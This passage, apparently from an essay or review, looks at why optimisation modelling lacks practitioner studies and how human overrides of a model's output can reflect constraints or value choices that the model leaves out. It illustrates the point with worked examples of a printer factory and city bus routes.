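Nahar and colleagues give part of the reason in their review of 50 studies of machine-learning practitioners. Much of this research was inspired by a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues on the engineering problems of keeping a machine-learning system running. Companies were struggling to turn promising prototypes into products, and most of the studies appeared from 2019 onwards. Thirty were published at software engineering venues, 11 in human–computer interaction and two in AI ethics. Researchers in software engineering and human–computer interaction already treated an account of how professionals work as a publishable result. It seems likely,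 though the review doesn't test it, that machine learning gained its practitioner studies by attracting researchers from these fields, and that optimisation has mostly lacked them. Lawless and colleagues place their interviews in human–computer interaction and remark that the field has largely overlooked optimisation.

The prospect of a software tool also seems to attract research on developers. The older studies of optimisation formulation were by people who wanted to automate it or teach it by computer, and the 2025 interviews followed a wave of language models that write formulations. If that pattern holds, developers will now get more attention, but mainly for the steps that software might take over. Interviews about other problems, such as why a sales office never heard of a project, are less useful to people building formulation tools.

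More studies would not settle every question. Most of the 50 machine-learning studies record what practitioners find difficult, so they don't show which ways of working lead to better systems. But they give researchers problems to investigate, including the difficulty of turning a business goal into something a model can measure, which optimisation developers also describe.

### How the gap distorts the study of overrides

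Researchers who study only how managers use a model's output can mistake a fault in the model for an error by the manager, as they might have done with the supermarket managers who moved orders to quiet days.

Suppose the printer factory's manager overrides the model on 50 days out of 100, making 18 colour and 17 black-and-white printers. On 30 of those days, the sales office has correctly warned that only 18 colour printers will sell. On the other 20 days, the manager overrides the model out of habit, and all 20 colour printers in the model's plan would have sold, as they would on the days without an override. A researcher who has only the model and the log will count a $260 loss for every override and conclude that the manager's bias costs $13,000.

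| What the factory does | Profit over 100 days | Compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the manager override, as now | $492,000 | – |
| Bans overrides | $493,000 | +$1,000 |
| Adds the sales limit to the model and follows the plan | $497,200 | +$5,200 |

The true cost of the overrides is $1,000, because the sensible ones gain $4,200 and the habitual ones lose $5,200. Banning overrides would recover only that $1,000. Correcting the model is worth five times as much, but nobody would think of it from the log alone. The researcher would have to ask the developer what the model leaves out and why, or at least ask the manager what happened on the 30 days.

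In field studies, researchers usually take the model's formulation as given, so by default they treat an unexplained override as evidence of the user's bias. Until someone checks, the override is equally good evidence that the model is missing a constraint.

### Value choices inside the model

Sales figures can settle the argument over colour printers, but some omissions are harder to judge because they concern what the organisation should want. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) identifies value judgements in each step of building an optimisation model. Choosing an objective requires ranking goals, and defining the decision requires an assumption about who is entitled to make it. A constraint can express a moral requirement, but it gives no reason to do more than meet it.

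They illustrate this with a city's public transport. The city can let private firms maximise profit as long as they provide some service to low-income neighbourhoods, or it can have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money.

The results can be far apart, as an invented example illustrates. A city has ten buses. A bus on a busy route makes a profit of €300 a day, while a bus in a low-income neighbourhood loses €200 and serves 400 people. The private operator's contract requires at least two buses in those neighbourhoods, and the public agency must not make a loss overall.

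| Model | Buses in low-income neighbourhoods | People served there | Daily surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit, with at least two buses there | 2 | 800 | €2,000 |
| Maximise people served there, without a loss | 6 | 2,400 | €0 |

The operator will never voluntarily send a third bus, because it would cost €500 a day. The city could get the agency's result from the operator by requiring six buses instead of two, so what matters is who picked the number and how. The agency's plan isn't automatically better, since the city might have a better use for €2,000 a day.

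Suppose a depot manager working under the first model sends a third bus to a low-income neighbourhood. The company's records will show an override that lost €500. Under the second model, the same decision served 400 more people at a cost the city could afford. Later data cannot show which score is correct, because the two models are built on different views of what the buses are for.

Some resistance to optimisation is also about who decides. Laufer and colleagues cite an analysis of why financial firms were slow to adopt software that chooses investments. According to that analysis, the main reason was political, since using the software properly meant reorganising the firm and how it managed investments. Laufer and colleagues interpret this as managers not wanting to hand power to quantitative analysts. Researchers who looked only at the managers' decisions could have called the resistance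 algorithm aversion or status quo bias. But the managers may have understood the software well and objected to the assumption that the decision belonged to whoever ran it.

Laufer and colleagues also distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. In their example, a custom shirt company uses a model to minimise the cost of its cloth, and the model recommends a new factory where working conditions are dangerous. The omission is careless if the developer didn't know about the conditions and deliberate if they did. The equations are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as the project's correspondence or an interview with the developer. Without that evidence, the company's records will make a buyer who rejects the recommendation and stays with the old factory look as if they overpaid for cloth.
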